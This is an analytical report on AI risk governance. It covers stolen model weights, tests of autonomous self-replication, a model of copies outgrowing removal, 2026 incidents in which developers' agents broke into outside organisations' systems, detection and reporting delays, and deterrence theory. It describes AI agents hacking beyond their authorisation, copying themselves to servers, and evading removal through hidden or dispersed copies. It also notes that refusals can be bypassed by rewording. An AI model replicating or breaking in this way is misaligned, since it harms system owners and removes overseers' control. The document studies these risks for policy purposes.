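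A lead of a few months is enough to do some kinds of harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026. A state could spend those months using a stolen model to find software flaws and break into another country's ministries or power companies. It might keep that access for years after open-weight models caught up. A few months could also decide a close race to develop more powerful AI, especially if the stolen model speeds up the thief's own research.

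A thief can retrain a stolen model to answer even the most dangerous requests, and the harm from this loss of safeguards does not depend on a lead. Khanna drew a similar distinction in his letters. He feared that China would use stolen weights to close the gap with the United States, but that a hostile group outside any government could use them to endanger humanity. Such a group needs only a model that can help it do what it wants. A stolen model that can help people make a biological weapon will still be able to do so two years later, even if every competitor has a better one.

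A stolen model may remain more dangerous than published models long after they match it on Epoch's index if its training data included material left out of theirs. People can also remove the safeguards from published models, but those models may still lag behind in some subjects. Bengio and colleagues describe developers removing harmful material from the training data before they publish a model, which can be ten times more effective at preventing harmful retraining than defences added afterwards.

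## Autonomous replication

In autonomous replication, an AI system finds machines for its copies, pays for them and avoids being caught, all of which a human thief would have to do after stealing a model's weights. Each copy can then make more.

### Degrees of replication

A working copy of an AI system needs the weights, the software that runs them, the system's instructions, and a computer with suitable chips. Companies start such copies every day to serve more customers. An AI system that starts a copy on the company's own machines because an engineer told it to does not breach a prohibition on autonomous replication.

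The crossing begins when a system starts a copy of itself on another computer without authorisation. The copy is unauthorised even if a criminal ordered the system to spread, because the computer's owner has not agreed. One unauthorised copy is usually recoverable, since the owner can delete it once somebody finds it. The harm may become irreversible when the copies multiply faster than people can remove them. The time to irreversible harm (H) runs from the first unauthorised copy until nobody can remove the population of copies without unacceptable expense or disruption.

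If the model's weights are public, responders can't delete every file, but they can still try to stop every copy that is running without permission.

### Tests of separate abilities

To sustain a population of copies, a system has to obtain its own weights, obtain computers (and usually the money to rent them), install itself on those computers, and stay there when people try to remove it. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of these abilities. RepliBench uses simplified versions of real tasks, such as passing the identity checks that financial services require or buying computing capacity from a cloud company.

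*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 evaluations. The score counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of its attempts would get credit for a task about half the time. The measure is generous, because outside a test a failed attempt might alert somebody.

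The AI Security Institute later published results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 states that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and that two models exceeded 60 per cent by summer 2025. The leading models were better at obtaining computers and money than at installing themselves on the machines and staying there, and irreversibility depends most on whether they can stay. The institute thought these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it saw no model try to replicate spontaneously.

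RepliBench tests each ability separately, but a real system would need to use them in sequence and avoid detection throughout. If it had a 60 per cent chance of completing each of four independent steps, it would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world.

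### The Fudan claim of 2024

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that frontier AI systems had "surpassed the self-replicating red line". They had given two models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, the software to operate a computer and told them to copy themselves. The Meta model produced a separate running copy in 50 per cent of its trials, and the Alibaba model did so in 90 per cent. In a follow-up the next year, a smaller Alibaba model succeeded 70 per cent of the time.

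Whether the models crossed a red line depends on how the line is worded. The Beijing scientists' statement forbids the ability to replicate without people's approval and help, and the models came close to this because they needed no help once they had started. But the researchers had asked for the copies and given the models access to the machines, and nobody was trying to stop them. The models didn't have to steal, pay for or hide anything. The experiments were an early warning because they showed that a model could copy itself on command, but they provided almost no evidence about whether the copies could survive attempts to remove them.

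In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication as speculative. They weighed supporting evidence from the Fudan group's follow-up against contrary evidence from the first RepliBench results. Neither study showed copies sustaining themselves against realistic obstacles. The rating covers only models released up to mid-2025, so it was already dated when it appeared in October 2026. They add that a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly. For example, researchers could not responsibly release a self-copying system to find out whether anyone can remove it.

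### A test with break-ins

In the main evaluation of 2026, Air and colleagues at the research organisation Palisade asked models to break into a vulnerable server and set up a working copy of an AI system there. Alibaba's Qwen models, whose weights are public, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead.

| Model | Success when the model did not refuse | Success in all runs |
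|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

The two columns differ because some models often refused the task. Refusals offer limited protection because a user can often get around them just by rewording the request.

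In a separate demonstration, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no further human help.

These results are much stronger evidence than the Fudan tests, because the models had to break in. But the researchers built the servers, gave each one a weakness that was easy to exploit, left out the usual defences and told the models where the servers were. Outside the laboratory, a system would have to find vulnerable machines with suitable chips, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle. Nobody tried to remove the copies, and each copy in the chain made only one successor. None of these tests, and apparently none of the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, produced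 a growing population of copies that people tried and failed to remove.

A system also needs a reason to replicate. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which more than half of the tested models tried to copy themselves when they were under operational pressure and had access to a computer cluster. Such attempts usually depend on a situation researchers set up. But a criminal or a government could order a system to replicate, so the lack of spontaneous attempts is only partly reassuring.

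Anthropic and OpenAI now give autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's February 2026 policy no longer lists it among the capabilities that trigger the company's third level of safeguards. OpenAI treats it as a research topic, so it no longer delays releases.

### Growth against removal

A simple model shows when people can eliminate a population of copies. All its numbers are illustrative. Suppose the population doubles every g days, and responders remove a fraction r of the copies each day. After one day, N copies become

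N × 2^(1/g) × (1 − r).

The population shrinks if 2^(1/g) × (1 − r) is less than 1, which means that

r > 1 − 2^(−1/g).

The table applies this to several doubling times. The last column starts with 100 copies and assumes that responders remove 10 per cent a day.

| Doubling time | Daily removal needed to shrink the population | Copies after 30 days at 10% removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | more than 50% | over 4 billion |
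| 3 days | more than 21% | about 4,300 |
| 7 days | more than 9.4% | 83 |
| 14 days | more than 4.8% | 19 |
| 30 days | more than 2.3% | 8 |

The same effort that nearly wipes out a population that doubles slowly hardly affects one that doubles quickly. Nobody knows the real doubling time. Each copy in the Palisade tests took 30 to 60 minutes, but finding the next suitable machine could take days or fail altogether.

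Responders may also be limited in how many copies they can remove each day, say 50. A population that doubles every week grows by about 10.4 per cent a day, so it gains 50 copies a day once it reaches about 480, which takes about 62 days from a single copy. If removal starts after that, the responders fall further behind every day unless they find more staff or better tools, so H is about 62 days. If they need three weeks after detection to start removing copies, the response window is 41 days. If the population doubles every day, it passes the critical size of 50 in less than six days, so the window is negative.

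Exponential growth can't continue for long, because the world has far fewer than four billion suitable machines. This shortage limits the population of copies but may not eliminate it. When responders delete a copy without repairing the weakness that let it in, they free the machine for another copy. To eliminate the population, they have to keep removing copies faster than new ones appear, even when few are left and free machines are easier to find.

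The model also assumes that every copy is equally easy to find. Suppose 95 of 100 copies are easy to find and five are well hidden. If responders remove half of the visible copies each day, less than one is left after a week. But if the hidden five double every week and nobody finds them, the population is back to 100 after about a month. Responders who count only the copies they know about would think they had nearly finished.

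### The case for recovery

Penalties may have no effect on an AI system, so the main response to replication is to remove the copies. The argument that removal could work for weeks or longer starts from the cost of running a copy. Air and colleagues estimate that renting the two H100 chips Qwen3.5-122B needs costs $5 to $8 an hour, or $120 to $192 a day. At the same price per chip, running a two-terabyte model on 25 H100s would cost $1,500 to $2,400 a day. A thousand copies would need 25,000 chips and cost roughly $2 million a day.

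A system would have to earn or steal that money, or take over other people's machines. Cloud companies can check who their customers are and cut off those who don't pay. The owner of a hijacked server loses the use of expensive chips and so has a reason to investigate. Once responders know where the copies are, they can disconnect the machines or cut the power to a data centre. Humans would still control nearly all the chips and could guard new ones more carefully, so the copies' position might get worse over time.

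The argument is weaker for small models. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single older chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and it fits on a high-end consumer graphics card. Small models are generally less capable, so their copies might do less damage and be worse at avoiding removal. But small models are improving quickly, and millions of ordinary computers are much harder to watch than a few thousand data centres.

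### The case against recovery

In 2024 METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, described rogue replication as a distinct class of danger, in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Human-level agents might be hard to remove completely, even with a serious effort by governments. They could split into many separate groups that used different hosts and methods, so that finding one group would not lead responders to the others. Police have often failed to eliminate hacker networks with a similar structure.

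Governments would also need time to work out what they were facing. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a crisis exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack. Attribution emerged as a key need for an international response, and about a week into the game the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The designers chose that interval, so it isn't evidence of how long attribution would really take. But during a week's delay, a population of agents that doubled every seven days would double, and one that doubled daily would grow 128-fold.

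If the copies spread worldwide, the remaining options are drastic. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice, and concludes that none is likely to be reliable.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to create electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. Vermeer estimated that covering a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses would take about 150 explosions. Buildings might shield the chips inside them, and the pulses could wreck the power grids that people need. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

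Another option is to shut down the internet. The United States might try to disable the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run these servers have their headquarters there. But many networks keep their own copies of this information, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would be even harder because it has more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the copies of the AI system. People would then have to find and delete them without using the internet, while hospitals, banks and power companies also tried to operate without it.

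Vermeer's study assumes an extreme case, in which a highly capable AI is spreading worldwide and threatens humanity. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to data centres, though he thinks they would probably be a critical part of any strategy. His findings suggest that governments have no good fallback if local measures fail, but they don't show that a few hundred copies on rented chips would be impossible to remove.

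His remaining option is to release other AI programs, either to find and delete the copies or to use up the computing capacity they need. Such programs are still speculative, and their makers might lose control of them as well. The programs would also have to spread across other people's computers, probably without the owners' permission, which is much the same behaviour a ban on autonomous replication would forbid.

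## How long it has taken to notice unauthorised AI activity

No AI system is publicly known to have spread beyond its operators' reach, so nobody has measured how long people would take to notice one that had. The closest evidence comes from 2026, when AI agents (which carry out long computer tasks by themselves) broke into other organisations' systems during training or testing. Their developers hadn't meant them to attack anything real and discovered most of the break-ins weeks or months later.

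### The incidents and their dates

| Incident | Act began | Noticed | Traced to the developer's model | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems | 11 July | By Hugging Face, 13–16 July; by OpenAI, 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June (18 June in the US) | By OpenAI, no later than 12 August; by the Australian government, 11 September | No later than 12 August | 24 September |
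| Anthropic models in three organisations' systems | April (the earliest) | 24 July, by Anthropic | 24 July | 30 July |
| Google model in three companies' systems | May | No date given | No date given | No date given |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's August technical report and Hugging Face's own *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructed the Australian dates from emails and text messages released in parliament on 23 November. The Anthropic dates come from Hamit's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Google case is poorly documented. A Ukrainian news item, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, mentions it in passing as the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic's earliest incident happened a month earlier.

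The agents that entered Hugging Face copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of parts of its systems. In Australia, the agent accessed internal files and aggregate health statistics, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. One of Anthropic's models took a company's credentials and accessed several hundred rows of its database. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A third broke into a company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

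### The delays

| Interval | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's earliest incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start until the developer knew | 9 days | Up to 54 days | 85–114 days |
| Developer's discovery until it told the victim | Same day | At least 29 days | 3 days |
| Start until the first public disclosure | 5 days | 97 days | 91–120 days |

OpenAI reportedly took ten days to tell Hugging Face. Almost all of that was detection time (D), because the company did not know until 20 July that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July it had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

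Hugging Face is the only victim known to have discovered the intrusion into its systems without help. Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal, learned of its breach from an OpenAI email. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's case had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its findings.

Even Hugging Face, which uses language models to screen its security data, was too slow to contain the attack. The agents went from running code in one place to having administrative access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. This happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face probably noticed on Monday at the earliest. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

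### Warnings that did not stop the tests

More than six weeks before the attack, around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led security staff to a test in which agents were probing the internal network, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. A second alert on 5 July showed that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

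The alarms had worked and people had investigated them, but the managers responsible for incident response had not understood what the agents' messages meant, so better sensors would not have solved the problem. OpenAI concedes that some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The evidence for the earlier warnings comes mainly from OpenAI. The company asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

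The incidents also give some idea of response time (L). OpenAI began removing the agents' accounts and access within hours of the alert on 19 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models that had driven the attack. They then found one more version in use and shut it down on 29 July. It took OpenAI ten days to find and stop every known version of the models, even though it had full control of its own computers.

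In Australia, OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September in a mailbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later, on Friday afternoon. They confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline the following Tuesday evening, a little over four days after reading the email. The prime minister's office heard about the breach four days after that.

OpenAI's first account to the Australian government was also incomplete. In the email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and an official briefing repeated this on 18 September. By the end of the month, OpenAI had acknowledged that the model had accessed some, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). An early report may give responders more time but also lead them to underestimate the breach.

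### Evidence already in the developers' records

Anthropic began its search after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July and found all three incidents by 24 July. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six were involved in the incidents. Evidence of the first incident had been in its records since April, so most of the delay occurred because the company had not looked for it. NDTV reported in *Anthropic AI Models Hacked 3 Organisations During Cybersecurity Tests* that the company acknowledged it could have done more to review its network logs and transcripts. OpenAI similarly discovered the Medicare breach only when it reviewed its records after the Hugging Face attack.

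A wider search can find more incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that Anthropic had discovered a fourth incident, in tests built by the same outside partner as the other three. In September Anthropic announced that METR would investigate independently and could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR's investigation might reveal whether the company's own searches missed anything.

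These searches were possible because the agents worked on their developers' computers, which recorded what they did. If a thief runs a stolen model, or a model copies itself to a stranger's server, the developer has no such record, so D could be much longer. D could be shorter for released products, which have some safeguards that these agents lacked. OpenAI claims that the monitoring it uses for its public services would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe.

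### What the delays do not measure

None of the incidents breached a treaty, since no treaty forbids such activity, and nobody has shown that the harm was irreversible. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Nobody can undo the copying of private files, but the company whose agents copied them was cooperating with the victim.

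The sample leaves out every breach that nobody has noticed, which makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose agents commit ten breaches in January, and people discover four after ten days and the other six after two years. In December, the median delay among known cases will be ten days, although the true median is two years. A breach from April 2026 cannot yet have taken a year to discover, so the table cannot yet include the longest delays.

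The number of incidents doesn't show how common they are either. In September OpenAI published six further reports of models misbehaving during training or evaluation, for example by inventing data or uploading files without permission. OpenAI cautioned that these reports did not indicate how often such behaviour occurs, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

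### Comparison with ordinary intrusions

Security companies have measured detection times for human intruders for much longer. M-Trends, an annual report from Google's subsidiary Mandiant, includes the median "dwell time", the number of days an intruder is inside a network before anyone notices. For the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2024, the median was 11 days. It was 10 days when the organisation found the intruder itself, 26 when an outsider warned it, and 5 when the attackers announced themselves, usually to demand a ransom.

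Hugging Face detected its intrusion faster than the overall median, while the Medicare breach and Anthropic's earliest incident took several times as long to discover. The comparison is rough because Mandiant's figures cover only its own cases, leaving out intrusions that nobody noticed and those that organisations handled alone or with another firm. Many human intruders also reveal themselves by demanding money, which the AI agents had no reason to do because they were looking for answers to test questions.

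The median time to detect an intrusion has fallen from more than 400 days in 2011 to 11 days. Part of the drop comes from better monitoring and part from the growth of ransom attacks, in which the criminal eventually has to contact the victim. Spies and thieves of model weights have no reason to make contact. Even 11 days is long compared with the 13 hours in which the AI agents spread through Hugging Face's systems.

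### Reporting deadlines

Several new rules require AI developers to report serious incidents quickly. The main ones are California's SB 53, in force since January 2026; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027; and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline | When the clock starts |
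|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | When the developer learns that its model was involved |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a theft of weights | 5 days | When the developer learns that its model was involved |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident |
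| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | When the developer discovers the incident |
| RAISE Act | Safety incident covered by the act | 72 hours | When the developer knows of the incident |

Each deadline runs from when the developer knows something, so the deadlines can shorten the time to disclosure but not the time to detection. Suppose a rule had required OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare breach within five days of learning of it. If OpenAI learned of the breach on 12 August, it would have had to report it by 17 August, 24 days before it sent its email on 10 September. The government would still have waited 59 days from the start of the breach, including 54 days before OpenAI learned of it.

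The actual rules might not have helped Australia even that much. Reports go to the EU's AI Office or to state authorities, which may not be able to respond, and the victim may be in another country. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident also covers a theft of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a laboratory could discover that its weights had been stolen and have no duty under that provision to tell California.

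When OpenAI published the six reports in September, it set itself targets of disclosing straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. That would be much faster than for the cases in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, which OpenAI discovered between 25 May and 9 August and published 38 to 114 days later. But complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, can take longer, and these would probably include break-ins like the ones at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. An analyst in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* also pointed out that the process is internal and voluntary.

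A deadline that starts at discovery can give a company a reason not to look, because it has nothing to report until it finds something. The EU code partly addresses this by asking companies to monitor outside sources, such as media reports and research papers, for incidents and to make it easy for users and others to report them. A duty to search internal records regularly would do more to shorten D. If a developer searched its transcripts every week and each search took three days, as Anthropic's first one did, it would discover a recorded breach within about ten days, provided the search detected it. That would have been early enough to tell Australia in June, but about nine days too late to stop the agents from spreading through Hugging Face.

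## Whether punishment can deter an act that cannot be undone

Even weekly searches of OpenAI's records would have come too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face. They might still have helped if the people running the tests had known that investigators would discover a break-in and punish someone for it. Supporters of AI red lines tend to doubt that such threats work against the worst outcomes. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, the essay on the OECD's AI policy site, says that lawsuits, fines and even criminal penalties may deal with some harms but "cannot deter behaviours that lead to irreversible loss of human control".

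The essay gives no argument for its claim that punishment cannot deter an irreversible act. Its reasoning is presumably that nobody can reverse a loss of control, so a penalty afterwards repairs nothing, and therefore the threat of a penalty prevents nothing. The last step doesn't follow, because the threat is meant to influence people who have not yet decided whether to act. Prison cannot bring back a murder victim, but few people conclude that threatening murderers with prison is pointless.

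Other premises would support the claim better. The people who cause a loss of control may not have chosen it, investigators may never find them, or nobody may be left to punish them. The penalty may be trivial beside what they hoped to gain, and an AI system may not care about penalties at all. Any of these could be true of a reversible harm and false of an irreversible one. The essay compares limits on AI behaviour with the safeguards against reactor meltdowns and plane crashes, so its argument may be mainly about accidents.

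### Nuclear first use

A nuclear attack on a city is about as irreversible as an act can be, and for most of the nuclear age governments have relied on the threat of retaliation to prevent one. Retaliation would not save any of the victims and would kill many more people. The threat can work only because the other side's leaders know about it before they decide whether to attack.

Deterrence also depends on weapons that survive the attack. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, disputed the common belief that two nuclear powers would deter each other automatically. A journalist had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, replied that even if the bombers stood at ten separate places in very strong shelters, a bomber would have about one chance in a million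 of surviving the attack. He concluded that deterrence requires a second-strike force, which can hit back after an attack.

Such a force has to clear six hurdles. Its owner must be able to afford it and run it safely in peacetime. The weapons must then survive the attack, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have dispersed or sheltered. If a weapon had an 80 per cent chance of clearing each of the last five hurdles, it would clear all of them about a third of the time. Wohlstetter thought the public badly overrated the existing force. In 1956 the average American bomber flew 31 hours a month, or about 4 per cent of the time, and some of those flights carried no bombs, yet many people believed that a third of the bombers were always in the air and ready to fight.

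Missile submarines later made the second strike much more secure, but *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* concludes that second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts believed. The paper describes American success in tracking submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War.

A missile attack is usually easy to attribute, because satellites can detect the heat of the launch within minutes and the missile's path shows where it came from. If someone hid a bomb in a shipping container, investigators might need weeks to trace it, and might never be certain. The threat of retaliation is therefore a stronger deterrent to a missile attack than to a smuggled bomb, even though both would do the same irreversible harm. A stolen copy of an AI model is more like the smuggled bomb, because it is also harder to trace.

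### Why anyone would retaliate

Once an attack has happened, retaliation can no longer prevent it. A government that cares about the consequences might then see no reason to kill millions of people in the attacking country. If a potential attacker expects the government to reason this way, the threat of retaliation loses its deterrent effect.

In "The Art of Commitment," a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling examined how governments make such threats believable, and observed that some threats are convincing without any effort. When Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody imagined that he had first analyzed whether this was the best policy. Britain's declaration of war over Poland, by contrast, was a policy decision, and an enemy could reasonably have doubted beforehand that it would come. Schelling tentatively suggested that the threats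 people readily believe are roughly those to defend the homeland, and that threats to fight over anything abroad need support.

He also noticed that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the person who makes it. His example, reproduced in Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff*, is a pedestrian who deters a truck by walking in front of it. The driver stops even though the pedestrian would be hurt much more in a collision.

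Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, listed four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would harm the threatener. He can bind himself irrevocably, put up something he will forfeit if he backs down, leave the other side unsure what it would be rational for him to do, or appear irrational. Governments enforcing an AI prohibition could most easily use the first two. For example, a law could automatically impose trade sanctions on any country found to have broken the rule, unless the legislature voted to lift them. This would make the threat more believable but leave less room for correcting a false accusation.

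Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagined a nation that could prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because spies would probably discover a bluff. Retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might endanger the human race, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry it out. But forming the intention would very probably prevent the attack, and then nobody would have to retaliate. Kavka concluded that it can be right to intend an act that would be wrong to carry out.

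The second paradox is that a rational and good person may be unable to form the intention that would save everyone, although a vengeful person could form it easily. She can't simply decide to intend an act that she knows she will have conclusive reasons not to do. Kavka considered ways around this. She could hand the decision to someone eager to punish, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. Failing that, she could try to make herself a worse person who would carry out the act. This led to Kavka's third paradox, that it could be right to corrupt oneself.

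Philosophers still disagree about whether carrying out such a threat can be rational. In 1984 David Gauthier defended making and carrying out some retaliatory threats, but by 1994 he defended only promises to cooperate (MacIntosh 2013). MacIntosh argues that a person can rationally make and carry out a retaliatory threat if he first changes his aims so that he wants to do what he threatens. This is close to Kavka's self-corruption, except that MacIntosh doesn't think it is irrational.

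The puzzle is probably less serious in practice than in theory. An attacker can't be sure that the surviving officers will decide not to retaliate, and even a 90 per cent chance that they will hold back is little comfort to a government that could lose all its cities. Kavka thought that bluffing would usually be promising and that few real situations would meet all his conditions. *Devils Bargains*, a reply to Kavka, agrees that ordinary cases of deterrence don't raise the paradox.

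Most penalties for breaking an AI prohibition would be ordinary in this sense. A court that fines a company or imprisons an engineer harms few innocent people, and it has good reason to carry out the sentence, at least so that its future threats are believed. Trade sanctions are harder to carry out because they also hurt exporters and the violator's citizens. A threat to bomb a nuclear-armed state's data centres would be much closer to Kavka's case, and few governments would believe it unless they thought the danger was extreme.

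### Other explanations for the absence of nuclear war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. This doesn't prove that retaliation deters, because many possible victims couldn't have retaliated. Schelling (2005) gave several examples. Nixon did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam. In 1973 Golda Meir did not authorise them against Egyptian armies that had crossed the Suez Canal, although no civilians were nearby. Margaret Thatcher did not consider them against Argentina's navy, and the Soviet Union lost a long war in Afghanistan without using them. Schelling attributed this restraint to a taboo, which he thought had grown stronger over the decades. Eisenhower had seemed to dismiss it, but ten years later Johnson was in awe of it.

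Luck may have helped too. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within ten years a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers disarmed drastically, and nobody seemed to think he was exaggerating. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) called the non-use of nuclear weapons either a stunning achievement or "stunning good fortune". *The Nuclear Taboo* (2003) also finds that researchers still lack a full explanation of how the tradition of non-use arose and persists.

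Fear of retaliation probably did play some part, though, in the restraint of the United States and the Soviet Union towards each other, since both governments spent enormous sums on second-strike forces and took the other side's seriously. The nuclear record is therefore decent evidence that punishment can help to prevent an irreversible act, but poor evidence of how reliably it does so. An AI prohibition would also start without a taboo. AI has not left a city in ruins, as nuclear weapons did, and many companies would be proud to announce the kind of training run that a treaty might forbid.

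### The conditions for deterrence by punishment

Nuclear retaliation can deter a missile attack because four conditions hold. Someone has to decide to launch. The victim will probably know who did it. The victim, or an ally, keeps the means to retaliate and may have the will. The attacker's leaders would lose something they value in the retaliation.

If any of the conditions fails completely, the threat has no effect. In most cases they hold only partly, and then the size of the penalty matters as well. A violator who simply compares gains with losses will hold back if

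p × S > G,

where p is the probability of punishment, S is the size of the penalty, and G is the gain from the breach.

Suppose investigators have a 50 per cent chance of discovering an illegal training run and, if they do, a 60 per cent chance of proving which company ordered it. The government then has a 50 per cent chance of imposing a penalty, because the company has good lawyers and political allies. Multiplying these gives a p of 15 per cent. If the company expects to gain $2 billion, the penalty must exceed $13.3 billion to deter it.

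Actual fines are much smaller. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for the developer of a general-purpose model is 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion would pay at most $1.5 billion. With p at 15 per cent, that fine would outweigh a gain of up to $225 million, but it could not outweigh a gain of $2 billion even if the company were certain to pay.

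The test can also explain why nuclear deterrence works despite so much doubt about whether anyone would retaliate. When S is the destruction of a country, p can be very small and the threat can still deter. AI penalties are less severe, so the chances of detection, attribution and enforcement matter much more.

A late penalty also deters less. If a company's managers discount the future at 20 per cent a year, a $10 billion fine five years from now is worth about $4 billion to them today. The executives who made the decision may have left by then with their bonuses. In the OkCupid case, nearly twelve years passed between the misuse of the photos and the settlement. Faster detection can therefore strengthen deterrence even if it comes too late to reverse the harm.

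Real people don't calculate this neatly. Criminologists mostly find that offenders respond more to the chance of being caught than to the length of the sentence, so doubling the penalty may not make up for halving the chance of being caught. Governments also misjudge each other's resolve. The formula is most useful for finding threats that would fail to deter even someone who calculated carefully.

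### Restoring the earlier position and punishing the violator

Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the American government's arms control agency, asked in 1961 what a government should do after it detects a violation. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he had already distinguished two kinds of military response. The injured country can restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, for example by carrying out the tests it had given up. It can also go further and leave the violator worse off than before.

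Restoration is a weak deterrent on its own, even when it works perfectly. Brad Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, quotes Iklé's summary of how a cheat might see it: "heads you lose, tails we're even". The cheat gains if nobody notices the violation and only returns to the starting position if somebody does, so the cheat loses nothing by trying.

Irreversibility removes restoration and leaves punishment. The cost of this can be calculated. If others can cancel the gain whenever they catch the violator, the violator keeps G with probability 1 − p and pays S with probability p. The threat works if

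p × S > (1 − p) × G.

If nobody can cancel the gain, the violator keeps G whether or not they are punished, so the threat of punishment deters them only if p × S > G. The table gives the smallest penalty sufficient to deter a breach worth $100 million to the violator.

| Probability of punishment | Penalty needed if others can cancel the gain | Penalty needed if the violator keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
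| 90% | $11 million | $111 million |
| 50% | $100 million | $200 million |
| 10% | $900 million | $1 billion |

Irreversibility always adds $100 million, the size of the gain, to the penalty needed for deterrence. This increase matters most when punishment is nearly certain. When a violator is likely to escape, the penalty already has to be huge, and the increase is relatively small. So if the threat of punishment fails to deter a secret theft of model weights, the low chance of catching the thief is probably a bigger reason than the inability to recall the copies.

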